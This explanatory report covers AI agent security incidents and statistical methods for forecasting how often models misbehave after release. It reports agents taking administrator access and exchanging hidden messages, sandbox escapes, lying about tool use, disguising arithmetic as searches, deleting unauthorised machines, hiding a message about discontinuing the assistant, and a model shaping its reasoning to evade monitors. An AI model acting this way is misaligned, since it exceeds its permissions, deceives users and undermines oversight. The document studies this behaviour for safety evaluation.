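OpenAI had an earlier warning from an incident on its own systems. By 26 June, agents had gained administrator access to an internal software store and were using it to exchange messages. An outage on 4 July led to a security investigation. OpenAI fixed the weakness that had given the agents this access, switched to a clean copy of the store and allowed experiments to restart on 7 July. By the next day, agents were exchanging messages again; the repair had closed one route without removing their reason to look for others.

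The investigation had substantial limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates and questions in scope and could redact private information. They could not run the model used by about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype not intended for release. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack. They found that its summaries often reflected the viewpoint of the agents under review, so the summaries may have been too charitable.

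Anthropic later gave its models a simplified simulation of the attack. None of its eight production models attacked the imitation Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 38% of runs after researchers deliberately trained it in environments that encouraged it to exploit flaws in scoring. This supports the idea that such training can cause wider misconduct. The production models' results are weaker evidence of how they would behave in deployment, because the scenario was simple and the models might have recognised it as a test.

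### Unusual conditions or a missed disposition?

The unusual test conditions may explain the agents' behaviour in these incidents. The evaluators had told agents to hack, switched off safeguards, and sometimes given them impossible tasks or false information. Changing those conditions often stopped the behaviour, as when the research model took the way out it was given or Opus 4.7 obeyed the operator's note.

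The other reading is that some models were already disposed to put the task ahead of other people's interests, and that earlier tests had failed to reveal this. Conditions alone cannot explain why Mythos 5 caused severe harm in 82% of the simulated hacking runs while Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 12% of runs in the same exercise. Mythos 5 also behaved badly at two organisations, once with a false statement about internet access and once without. OpenAI's agents went ahead while acknowledging that they were out of scope.

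The evidence fits a disposition that appears mainly under certain conditions. To forecast how often it will cause harm in deployment, a developer needs to know how common those conditions are as well as how the model behaves in them:

*H* = *q* × *h* × (1 − *b*)

Here *H* is the share of all tasks that end in this kind of harm, *q* is the share in which the dangerous conditions arise, *h* is how often the model would then act harmfully if there were no safeguards, and *b* is the share of those cases that safeguards stop. Suppose *h* is 33%, safeguards stop 90% of cases, and the conditions arise in one task in 100,000. The harm would then occur about once in 3 million tasks. If the conditions arose in one task in 1,000, it would occur about once in 30,000. The replication gives only a rough estimate of *h*, and the incidents provide almost no information about *q*.

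Anthropic found that the filters it ships to block cyber attacks would have stopped all three incidents it studied in depth. A separate system in its coding tool, which blocks dangerous actions by agents, would have stopped two of them, but it would have blocked only 7% of the research model's actions. People who use these products therefore have protection that the tests lacked.

Companies' own staff may not always have the same protection, because they sometimes run unreleased models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's prototype was one such model. AISI warns that agents used in internal research or privileged settings may cause harm. The incidents are more direct evidence about companies' internal use of such models than about customers asking a released model for help.

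Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyber attack. But its own software tests are a reason for some caution, because Mythos 5 often tried to get out of the sandbox during them without being told to hack. Those tasks were impossible to finish within the sandbox's limits, though, and Anthropic does not know how often customers unknowingly set such tasks.

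## How accurately can replayed conversations forecast deployment?

A company with customers can check its records to see how often they set impossible tasks. In deployment simulation, it has a new model continue real conversations from their openings and counts how often the model misbehaves. The count reflects both how often risky situations arise and how the model acts in them (*q* and *h* in the formula for harm), so the company doesn't have to estimate the two separately.

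Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. They pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, with tools and instructions like those it will have after release.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
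4. Language models with fixed written criteria grade every reply. The share they flag for each kind of misbehaviour is the forecast, which the team then freezes.
5. After release, the same graders read real conversations with the new model, and the team compares the results with the forecast.

The method replays only one reply per conversation, so it leaves out how users react to the new model. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates. Because the conversation openings are real, the model shows signs of suspecting a test about as rarely as in real use.

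### Four releases of GPT-5

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, more than half of them with GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden content, such as hate speech, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a search. GPT-5 served only as a starting point, so the team made forecasts for the three later models. It made those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect.

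It is easiest to forecast whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of some forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%), little better than chance. Half of the Challenging Prompts errors concerned extremist content, where no model had failed any of the prompts, so the test could not register a change. Replay's one error was for GPT-5.2, where it predicted that the rate of sexual content would fall by a third, but the rate rose by two-thirds.

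Forecasting the actual rate is harder. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, 15 of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two, four were off by a factor of two to four, and one was off by a factor of 21. These are some of the results, in cases per 100,000 replies:

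| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which a developer would want to know before release. But the nine largest errors for GPT-5.4 were all underestimates, which are more serious than overestimates for a safety property.

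### The forecast of no change

A much cheaper method is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Before seeing the results, the team had committed itself to testing whether replay was more accurate than this. It scored each forecast by how surprising the later count would be if the forecast were right:

*L* = −[*k* ln *p* + (*N* − *k*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

Here *p* is the forecast rate, *N* the number of real replies checked and *k* the number that showed the behaviour. A lower *L* is better.

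Replay scored better than the no-change forecast on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The test gave *p* = 0.66, so it provides no evidence that replay was more accurate overall. Replay's average was worse mainly because of fabricated facts. The old model's rate of fabrication was fairly close to the new model's, but replay predicted less than half the true rate. The score gives more weight to common behaviours, so this error worsened replay's average more than the 21-fold error on calculator hacking, which was about nine times rarer. Without fabricated facts, replay would have had the better average.

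Replay did better when a behaviour's rate changed substantially. It was closer than the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues attribute this to a constant bias in the replay, which matters most when the true rate has barely changed. Developers do not know before release which rates will change, which limits the usefulness of both this pattern and the 92% figure.

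The GPT-5.4 forecasts were also only partly made in advance. The team registered a first set in March 2026, before the release. It then made the replay more realistic and registered a second set in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. It later found two mistakes in its figures for the rival methods, and correcting them made replay look worse by comparison. In the final analysis, replay forecast rates better than estimates based on Challenging Prompts did (*p* = 0.047), but the team does not count this as confirmation because it made the corrections after seeing the results. The original March forecasts did not significantly beat either rival.

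The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour found none in GPT-5.4's real conversations. The team calculated that the audit would probably have found any that occurred in at least 3 of every 100,000 replies. A behaviour that common should appear about 20 times in a sample of 700,000, and the team assumed that the audit would notice anything that appeared at least 10 times. The main evidence for that assumption is a single case in hindsight, where running the audit on a replay of GPT-5.1 would have revealed calculator hacking before release.

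### The calculator that looked like a search

The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which a model does arithmetic in its browser and passes it off as a search. Replay predicted that the rate would fall sharply from GPT-5.2's, but it more than tripled, so a forecast of no change would have been much closer.

The forecasting error is too large to be explained by chance. The GPT-5.2 sample had roughly 200,000 replayed conversations. In a sample that size, a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 is three or four cases, while a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 would be about 70.

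To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 a second time, now on openings from its own conversations after release. This gave them three rates to compare:

- *F*, the forecast, from replaying GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations;
- *S*, from replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations;
- *R*, the real rate.

The total error is then the product of two factors:

*R*/*F* = (*R*/*S*) × (*S*/*F*)

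*R* and *S* describe the same model in the same kinds of conversation, so any difference between them must come from the replay environment. *S* and *F* share a model and an environment, so any difference between them must come from changes in the conversations.

Changed conversations never accounted for an error of more than a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least 8 to the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. The environment also accounted for most of each of the other large errors. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem it has since corrected. Calculator hacking requires a browser, so it may have been especially sensitive to how the replay handled tools.

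OpenAI considers this good news because improving a replay is easier than predicting what users will ask. A developer can also measure the environment's error before release by replaying the current model on its own conversations and comparing the results with its original behaviour. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.5 when it prepared the system card (a safety report published with a model) for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. The median error was again a factor of 1.5, and several errors were too large to be due to chance. An evaluator could use these measured errors to set a safety factor for the next forecast.

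Comparing replays of two models cancels out any distortion from the environment that affects both equally. OpenAI therefore replayed conversations with both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to forecast how Sol's behaviour would differ. It predicted about 30% fewer false claims of completed work and 10% less concealed uncertainty. It did not adjust its significance threshold of 0.1 for the number of comparisons, so for every 20 behaviours with no real change, about two would seem to have changed. The replay also showed no calculator hacking. The GPT-5.4 study is a reason not to rely heavily on that result, although OpenAI had changed the replay software since then.

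A single correct rate for a whole release would be hard to forecast, even with a perfect replay, because the typical behaviour's rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next. Some of this variation came from changes OpenAI made after release, such as new system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives). Forecasts might improve if developers used only the most recent conversations.

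Developers can also easily lose the chance to check a forecast. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5, made by replaying conversations with GPT-5.4. By the next system card, it had changed its software too much to fairly compare those forecasts with what happened in deployment.

### Standing in for an agent's tools

An agent's next step depends on files, programs and servers outside the conversation, and a coding session can involve hundreds of calls to them. A developer can rarely restore all of these to their earlier state, and giving an unreleased model access to the live ones is unsafe. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model, the tool simulator, write the responses the tools would have given.

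They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used GPT-5.4 in Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.5 took over for the final turn, while GPT-5.4 played the tools. The simulator had four aids:

- the record of the original session, so that it could return the same result to the same request and reproduce temporary failures;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands;
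- a searchable database of requests and responses from other sessions;
- read-only access to network services.

Another copy of GPT-5.4 then received the opening of each session with two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid helped on its own, and the gains seemed to add up when the aids were combined.

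A score near 50% means that this judge could not tell the endings apart, but the simulator may still have been wrong. For example, if the simulator reports success where a real server would have refused the agent's request, the transcript looks normal, but the agent never meets the obstacle that might have tempted it to use someone else's password. The score is also an average over ordinary sessions, so it is weak evidence about the rare ones in which severe misbehaviour occurs. The record of the original session helps least when the new model acts differently from the original one, which is when a forecast would be most valuable.

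A different judge may also notice more. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, simulated endings won 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra, though the sessions and models had also changed.

Comparing rates of misbehaviour is more informative. When the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding sessions, the rates only just agreed with those in real use to within the margin of error. Replay also predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions to which a reasonable user would strongly object, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI found increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's use of the model. In one case, the model could not find three virtual machines it had permission to delete, so it chose three others and deleted work on them. The agreement is encouraging, but some of the replayed openings came from staff using a nearly finished version of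 GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the forecast easier.

In September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks with both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Monitors flagged serious misbehaviour in 73 of Sol's replies and 34 of Astra's, a fall of 53%. If the two counts are independent, the 95% interval for Astra's rate is roughly 31% to 70% of Sol's, so the improvement is unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain. However, Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol. It also mentioned the possibility of a test more often, but when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had done so, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags.

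### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside evaluators cannot replay private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million chats. Volunteers produced them between April 2023 and May 2024 in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats with each of three GPT-5 models. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts were right about which would misbehave more, only modestly better than the 50% expected by chance.

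Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. This margin is wide, but the rates covered four orders of magnitude, so the forecasts could still separate common failures from rare ones. Replaying the old chats could also reveal new failures. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking in these replays about as often as in real use, although neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 was known for it.

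Developers usually keep their models' chains of thought private, which could make outside grading less reliable. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviours rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A grader that sees only a confident answer can hardly tell that the model is hiding its doubts.

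WildChat was a poor guide to six categories of agentic behaviour, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a job. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors for these categories were about 37 times as large as for the others. This is hard to reconcile with an average error of only 3.6 for misaligned behaviours, so the two figures probably use different kinds of average, and a few extreme misses may account for the larger one. Larger errors are unsurprising here because about two-thirds of the sampled chats contained at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

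Public chats also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 of them with 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that also had published Petri scores, the replays and Petri produced nearly identical rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.973. Petri's scenarios are meant to provoke high-stakes misconduct, whereas most WildChat conversations are mundane. The agreement could mean that ordinary chats reveal a model's tendency to serious misconduct, or equally that common faults, such as poor handling of uncertainty, largely determine Petri's overall scores. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which explanation is correct. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this check does not rule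 out that bias.

### Harms that old conversations miss

OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and then correcting for the imbalance. Suppose the failure happens only in conversations about one subject, which make up 1% of the total, and occurs once in 100,000 of them. A million replays on that subject should produce about 10 failures, and multiplying that failure rate by 1% gives the rate across all conversations. The evaluator has to know in advance which subject is dangerous.

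Old conversations also contain few requests that the old model could not handle. People ask more of a better model, and a new tool can create opportunities for harm that earlier users did not have. Changes in the conversations caused only modest forecasting errors for GPT-5.4, but its predecessors had broadly similar abilities, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same after a large jump in ability. After pausing internal use of its model for very long tasks, OpenAI concluded that a test should match the length of real tasks as well as their mix. Records from an agent that works for ten minutes do not include situations that arise twenty hours into a job. Developers can partly fill this gap with early internal use of the new model, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

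The final check cannot reveal some grading errors, because the same graders produce both the forecast and the later count. If they overlook half of all cases, both figures will be half what they should be, and the forecast can still look accurate. Many of the graders also depend on the model's written reasoning to recognise deception. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning revealed less about misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. Astra was also better at shaping its reasoning on request, for example by avoiding certain words. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, it succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. Some of the 53% fall in serious flags could therefore be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. This is more likely for deception than for highly destructive actions, many of which a monitor can recognise without the reasoning.

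Finally, only developers have the best data, and even that is incomplete. The ChatGPT forecasts covered only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and the API, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. An online shop's agent would probably use the API, so the error rates in the study may not apply to that agent.

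## How can an evaluator bound the gap that remains?

The online shop cannot assume that its forecasts will be as accurate as OpenAI's were for ChatGPT, but it can still work out from its tests how high its agent's failure rate might be. The simplest method needs only a count of test runs. Other methods give more useful answers but rely on assumptions about rare requests, past forecasts or the effect of changing the sandbox.

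### Tests with no failures

Suppose an agent completes *n* independent test runs without a failure. Its true failure rate, *r*, may still be above zero. The chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, and the evaluator looks for the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *r* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, the chance of seeing at least one failure in the test would be more than 95%, so 3/*n* is a 95% upper limit.

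In AISI's 2026 cyber test, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. If all 122 had been clean, the upper limit on the failure rate would have been 3/122, or about 2.5%. At that rate, a million uses would produce 25,000 failures. To show that failures occur less than once in a million uses, an evaluator would need 3 million clean runs.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the 122 runs repeated 12 scenarios, and every run of the same scenario ended the same way. The evaluator would have only 12 independent results, and the upper limit would be about 22%.

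The limit also applies only to the conditions tested. In the AI Security Institute's tests, Claude Mythos Preview never started to sabotage safety research, but it continued existing sabotage about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 did. A limit calculated from the first result would not apply to situations in which sabotage had already begun.

An evaluator may need to run even a single request many times, because language models generate text partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to several small models. When Llama-3.1-8B always generated the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the team instead sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

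### Conditions that nobody tested

Evaluators can extend the calculation to deployment by allowing for the conditions they left out. Let *e* be the share of deployment that lies outside the test, *p* the failure rate in the tested conditions and *u* the unknown failure rate elsewhere. The overall rate is

*r* = (1 − *e*)*p* + *eu*

Since *u* cannot be more than 100%, the true rate can exceed the tested rate by at most *e*.

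Suppose an evaluator measures 2 failures per 100,000 uses, but the test covers only 99% of deployment. In the worst case, the agent fails every time it meets an untested condition, so the upper limit on the overall rate is about 1,002 per 100,000, some 500 times the measured rate. More runs of the same test would hardly lower this limit, because it would still be 1,000 per 100,000 if the measured rate were zero. Even if the agent failed in only 1% of untested uses, the overall rate would be about 12 per 100,000, six times the measured rate.

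A model's failure rate can differ greatly between similar requests. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would respond harmfully to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes roughly once in 8 million tries, but to the riskiest rewording of it 28% of the time. An evaluator who tested only the original wording would have missed this risk.

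The shop can estimate part of *e* from its records. If 3% of customers send photographs and the sandbox contained none, *e* is at least 3%. The shop could reduce *e* by testing photographs, or by having the agent pass those conversations to staff. The shop cannot count conditions it has not thought of, or predict exactly how customers will use a new agent.

Evaluators can also be wrong about what they tested. Anyone who had estimated *e* from the prompts in Anthropic's four intrusions would have wrongly assumed that the agents had no internet access.

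### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

Developers with many millions of users have to worry about failures too rare for ordinary testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate these from the requests that came closest to producing a failure. A model may refuse a request in every test but still have a small chance of answering it harmfully. The team measures this chance, *p*, for each request and converts it to a score:

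*s* = −ln(−ln *p*)

A higher score means a higher risk. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, the top scores should often follow a straight line:

*s*(*n*) = *A* + *B* ln *n*

Here *s*(*n*) is the score that one request in *n* reaches. The team finds *A* and *B* from the ten riskiest test requests, then extends the line to a larger number of requests.

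Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 requests and finds that one in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of a harmful answer (a score of −2.22), and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance (a score of −1.93). The score rises by about 0.29 when *n* increases tenfold. If that trend continued, the score would reach −1.36 at one request in 100,000, which corresponds to a chance of about 2%. The evaluator would then expect the riskiest of 100,000 requests to produce a harmful answer about once in 50 tries, even if no test had produced one.

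Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer in the whole deployment. With 1,000 test requests, these forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

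Most of these experiments measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, so they missed other wordings of the same information. A line through ten points can also shift considerably if one or two are unusual. Most importantly, the method assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same population. An attacker who invents a new kind of request after release breaks that assumption.

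### Making failures common, then correcting for it

A technique called importance sampling lets evaluators study rare failures without waiting for them. They build an altered version of the model that fails often, collect its answers, and give each one a weight according to how likely the original model would have been to write it. For *k* answers, the estimated failure rate is

*r* ≈ (1/*k*) × Σ *h*ᵢ*P*(*x*ᵢ)/*Q*(*x*ᵢ)

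Here *h*ᵢ is 1 if answer *x*ᵢ is a failure and 0 otherwise. *P* and *Q* are the probabilities that the original and altered models would write that answer.

Suppose the altered model fails in 50 of 500 answers, and the original model is one-thousandth as likely to write each of those 50. Each failure then gets a weight of 0.001. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimated failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for the original model. At that rate, 500 answers collected from the original model would have about a 95% chance of containing no failures.

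Angell and colleagues used steering to make their altered models. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates for harmful requests. They studied single replies from small models that do not reason before answering, and used another model to judge which replies were harmful.

The method can give very inaccurate estimates when the altered model fails in different ways from the original. Suppose the original makes two kinds of error equally often, but the altered version almost never makes one of them. Most samples will contain only the other kind, so the estimate will be about half the true rate. Occasionally a sample will include the rare error with a very large weight, and the estimate will be far too high.

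Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, reduce this problem by training the altered model to fail more often while keeping it close to the original. They tested the method on events as rare as one in a billion, choosing events whose true probability they could establish independently. For events rarer than one in 10 million on GPT-2, they needed only 128 answers per estimate once the altered model was ready. On average across these events, 95% of repeated estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true value, which is accurate enough to tell a one-in-a-billion failure from a one-in-a-million failure.

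GPT-2 is tiny by 2026 standards. Agents pose a further difficulty because an answer's weight is the product of a ratio for every token in it, so small differences compound. If the original model were 1% more likely than the altered one to choose each token, a 1,000-token answer would have a weight of about 21,000. Agents can write many times more tokens than that in a single task.

Both studies of importance sampling relied on access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators usually lack. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used only the models' answers. They generated random prompts, then repeatedly kept those that produced the most extreme behaviour and varied them slightly, until the behaviour passed a chosen threshold. If two rounds each keep the top 10%, and 30% of the final prompts pass the threshold, the estimated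 probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3%.

Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write excessively long answers. But the prompts were randomly generated, and the team warns against treating the results as deployment rates. The method also requires a behaviour that varies by degree, as answer length does. The shop's agent either invents a refund or does not, so the shop would first need a way to measure how close a conversation came to a false claim.

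### A safety factor from past forecasts

The Shuttle's engineers set the error margins on their predictions by looking at how far earlier aircraft had departed from predictions in flight. AI developers can similarly multiply each forecast by a safety factor based on their past errors.

Williams and colleagues list 18 forecasts of forbidden content for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, a small record to start from. The worst underestimate was for violent wrongdoing by GPT-5.2. They predicted 6.2 cases per 100,000 replies and measured 24.9, which is 4.0 times as many. A cautious developer might have rounded this factor up to 5 and multiplied its forecasts for GPT-5.4 by that.

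That factor would have covered 19 of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4. It would have failed for calculator hacking. The forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 would have given a limit of 8.5, but the measured rate was 35.2. Calculator hacking depends on a browser, and none of the 18 earlier forecasts covered a behaviour that does. The developer would have been using the factor outside the conditions it came from, much as the Shuttle's engineers relied on data from slower aircraft.

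A larger factor would have covered calculator hacking, but at a cost to other forecasts:

| Safety factor | GPT-5.4 forecasts covered | Limit for calculator hacking (measured: 35.2) | Limit for lying about tools (measured: 206.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 of 20 | 3.4 | 396 |
| 3 | 17 of 20 | 5.1 | 595 |
| 5 | 19 of 20 | 8.5 | 991 |
| 21 | 20 of 20 | 35.7 | 4,162 |

With a factor of 21, the developer would have to plan for the model to lie about its tools in more than 4% of replies, about 20 times the rate OpenAI later found. Cobleigh describes the same difficulty for aircraft. If engineers allow for errors that are too severe, they may conclude that a sound design is uncontrollable, or sacrifice performance unnecessarily.

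Even a factor of 21 would not be safe for the next release. If the next 20 forecast errors came from the same distribution as these 20, the largest of all 40 would be equally likely to fall in either group, so there would be an even chance that at least one new forecast missed by more than the worst old one.

Low forecasts also need an allowance for chance. A rate of 1.7 per 100,000 is only about three cases in 200,000 replies, and a true rate of 3.9 per 100,000 would produce three or fewer 5% of the time. Multiplying 3.9 by 5 gives 19.5, which is closer to 35.2 than the 8.5 obtained from 1.7, but still well below it.

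A developer should exclude an error from the record only after showing that its cause has gone. A developer might argue for excluding calculator hacking, because OpenAI has since corrected the software that probably caused it. Cobleigh left out some of the lifting-body data for comparable reasons, including too few test manoeuvres and immature methods of prediction. The developer can check whether the cause has gone by replaying the current model on its own conversations.

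On this evidence, a factor of about 5 is defensible for forbidden content in ordinary chats if the new model and its users are similar to the previous ones. It is too small for behaviour that depends on tools, unless the replay has already reproduced the current model's behaviour accurately.

The developer could also multiply the higher of the forecast and the current model's measured rate. GPT-5.2's rate of calculator hacking was 11.0 per 100,000, so a factor of 5 would have given a limit of 55, above the measured 35.2. This rule would have covered all 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, but such a rule is easy to find after seeing the results, so developers should test it on later releases before trusting it. It would also have offered no extra protection when calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, because there was no recorded rate for the previous model.

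### Changing one artifact at a time

The shop has no record of past forecasts, but it can measure how much particular sandbox artifacts affect its results. Suppose its dummy payment service fails 1% of the time and the agent makes false refund claims in 0.2% of conversations. When the shop raises the failure rate to 3%, false claims rise to 0.4%. The real service fails 9% of the time during busy periods.

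If each extra percentage point of payment failures adds the same amount to the false-claim rate, that rate will be 1.0% when 9% of payments fail. If each point instead multiplies the odds of a false claim by the same factor, the rate will be about 3.1%. Both curves fit the two measurements perfectly. The shop can choose between them by running a test at 5% payment failures, where they predict false-claim rates of 0.6% and 0.8%. It can also avoid extrapolating by setting the dummy service to fail 9% of the time.

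Evaluators can study many artifacts together if they vary each one independently. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, did this in 11 simulated workplaces with 23 models. In one workplace, for example, an assistant that sorts messages could hide one that recommended discontinuing it. The team varied 12 features, from whether the model's instructions gave it a goal to the date on which the scenario took place. They then fitted a formula to more than 600,000 results:

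*r*/(1 − *r*) = exp(*b* + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*₁₂)

The left-hand side is the odds of unsanctioned behaviour. Each *c* is the effect of one feature, so each feature multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, or a rate of 33% to 50%.

Some of the largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between its goals and people's, and telling it to act independently or to consult someone. Explicitly discouraging it from acting in ways people would disapprove of also had a large effect. An evaluator whose sandbox differs from the finished product in any of these respects should probably correct that difference before making the simulated environment look more realistic.

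Järviniemi and colleagues make no claim about how often the behaviour would occur in deployment. Their first scenarios typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so they changed the scenarios until some appeared. They point out that this can also distort comparisons: if evaluators adjust a threatening scenario until a model misbehaves and then remove the threat, misbehaviour may fall simply because they tuned the scenario with the threat in place. To reduce this problem, they adjusted scenarios using randomly chosen combinations of features and randomly chosen models.

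The formula also assumes that the features do not reinforce one another. The settings the team listed allow up to 7.4 million combinations in a single workplace, while the study averaged about 2,400 results per model in each workplace. A dangerous combination could easily go unnoticed, as one did in Anthropic's tests before the 2026 intrusions.

### Comparing independent sandboxes

The shop could ask three teams to build separate sandboxes. If they measured false-claim rates of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4%, the shop would know that the choice of sandbox can at least double or halve the result. Like the Shuttle's tolerances, this spread is only the smallest error to expect. If all three teams invented polite customers, the real rate could be well above 0.4%.

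Comparing sandboxes is useful only if they differ in the features that matter. All four of Anthropic's intrusions happened in exercises from the same supplier and shared one configuration error. Several of the 11 workplaces in Järviniemi and colleagues' study were variations on a single scenario, so the study provides fewer than 11 independent checks.

Wide disagreement between estimates is still a useful warning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 misbehaved at very different rates in Anthropic's hacking and software tests, and Eshra and colleagues found that their estimates varied substantially with how they generated prompts. When a result depends this much on the test, an evaluator should report the range instead of an average.

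### An upper estimate of capability

To bound a dangerous capability, evaluators can try to make the test more favourable to the agent than deployment will be. They give the agent the best available scaffold, a large budget and no safeguards, and treat its score as an upper estimate of what an attacker could achieve.

They also have to allow for repeated attempts. If an agent succeeds in a share *s* of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

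1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ

Claude Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack on a company in 3 of 10 attempts. At a success rate of 30%, an attacker with ten independent attempts would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. But if the company had defenders, the first failed attempt might alert them and make later attempts much harder.

Strong elicitation gives a true upper estimate only if more effort would not raise the score. Evaluators can check this by increasing the budget until the score stops improving. Mythos Preview's score was still rising at the AI Security Institute's budget of 100 million tokens, so it was a lower limit on what the model could do in the test network, even though that network was easier than a real target.

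A score that has stopped rising may also understate what the model can do. The scaffold may be limiting the agent, as CyAgent did with GPT-5 on the university network, or the model may be underperforming on purpose. An upper estimate also goes out of date when somebody finds a better scaffold or releases a new version of the model.

Testing at full strength can be dangerous, as AISI's cyber test showed. AISI now requires its evaluators to justify any internet access instead of granting it by default, and is adding detailed network controls. These changes may reduce the risk of another incident, but they could also give the agent less favourable conditions than it would have in a real attack.

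### Limited release

Only real use can show whether these limits were wide enough. Aircraft engineers check this with flight tests in small steps, and AI developers can check it by releasing a model to a few users before offering it to everyone.

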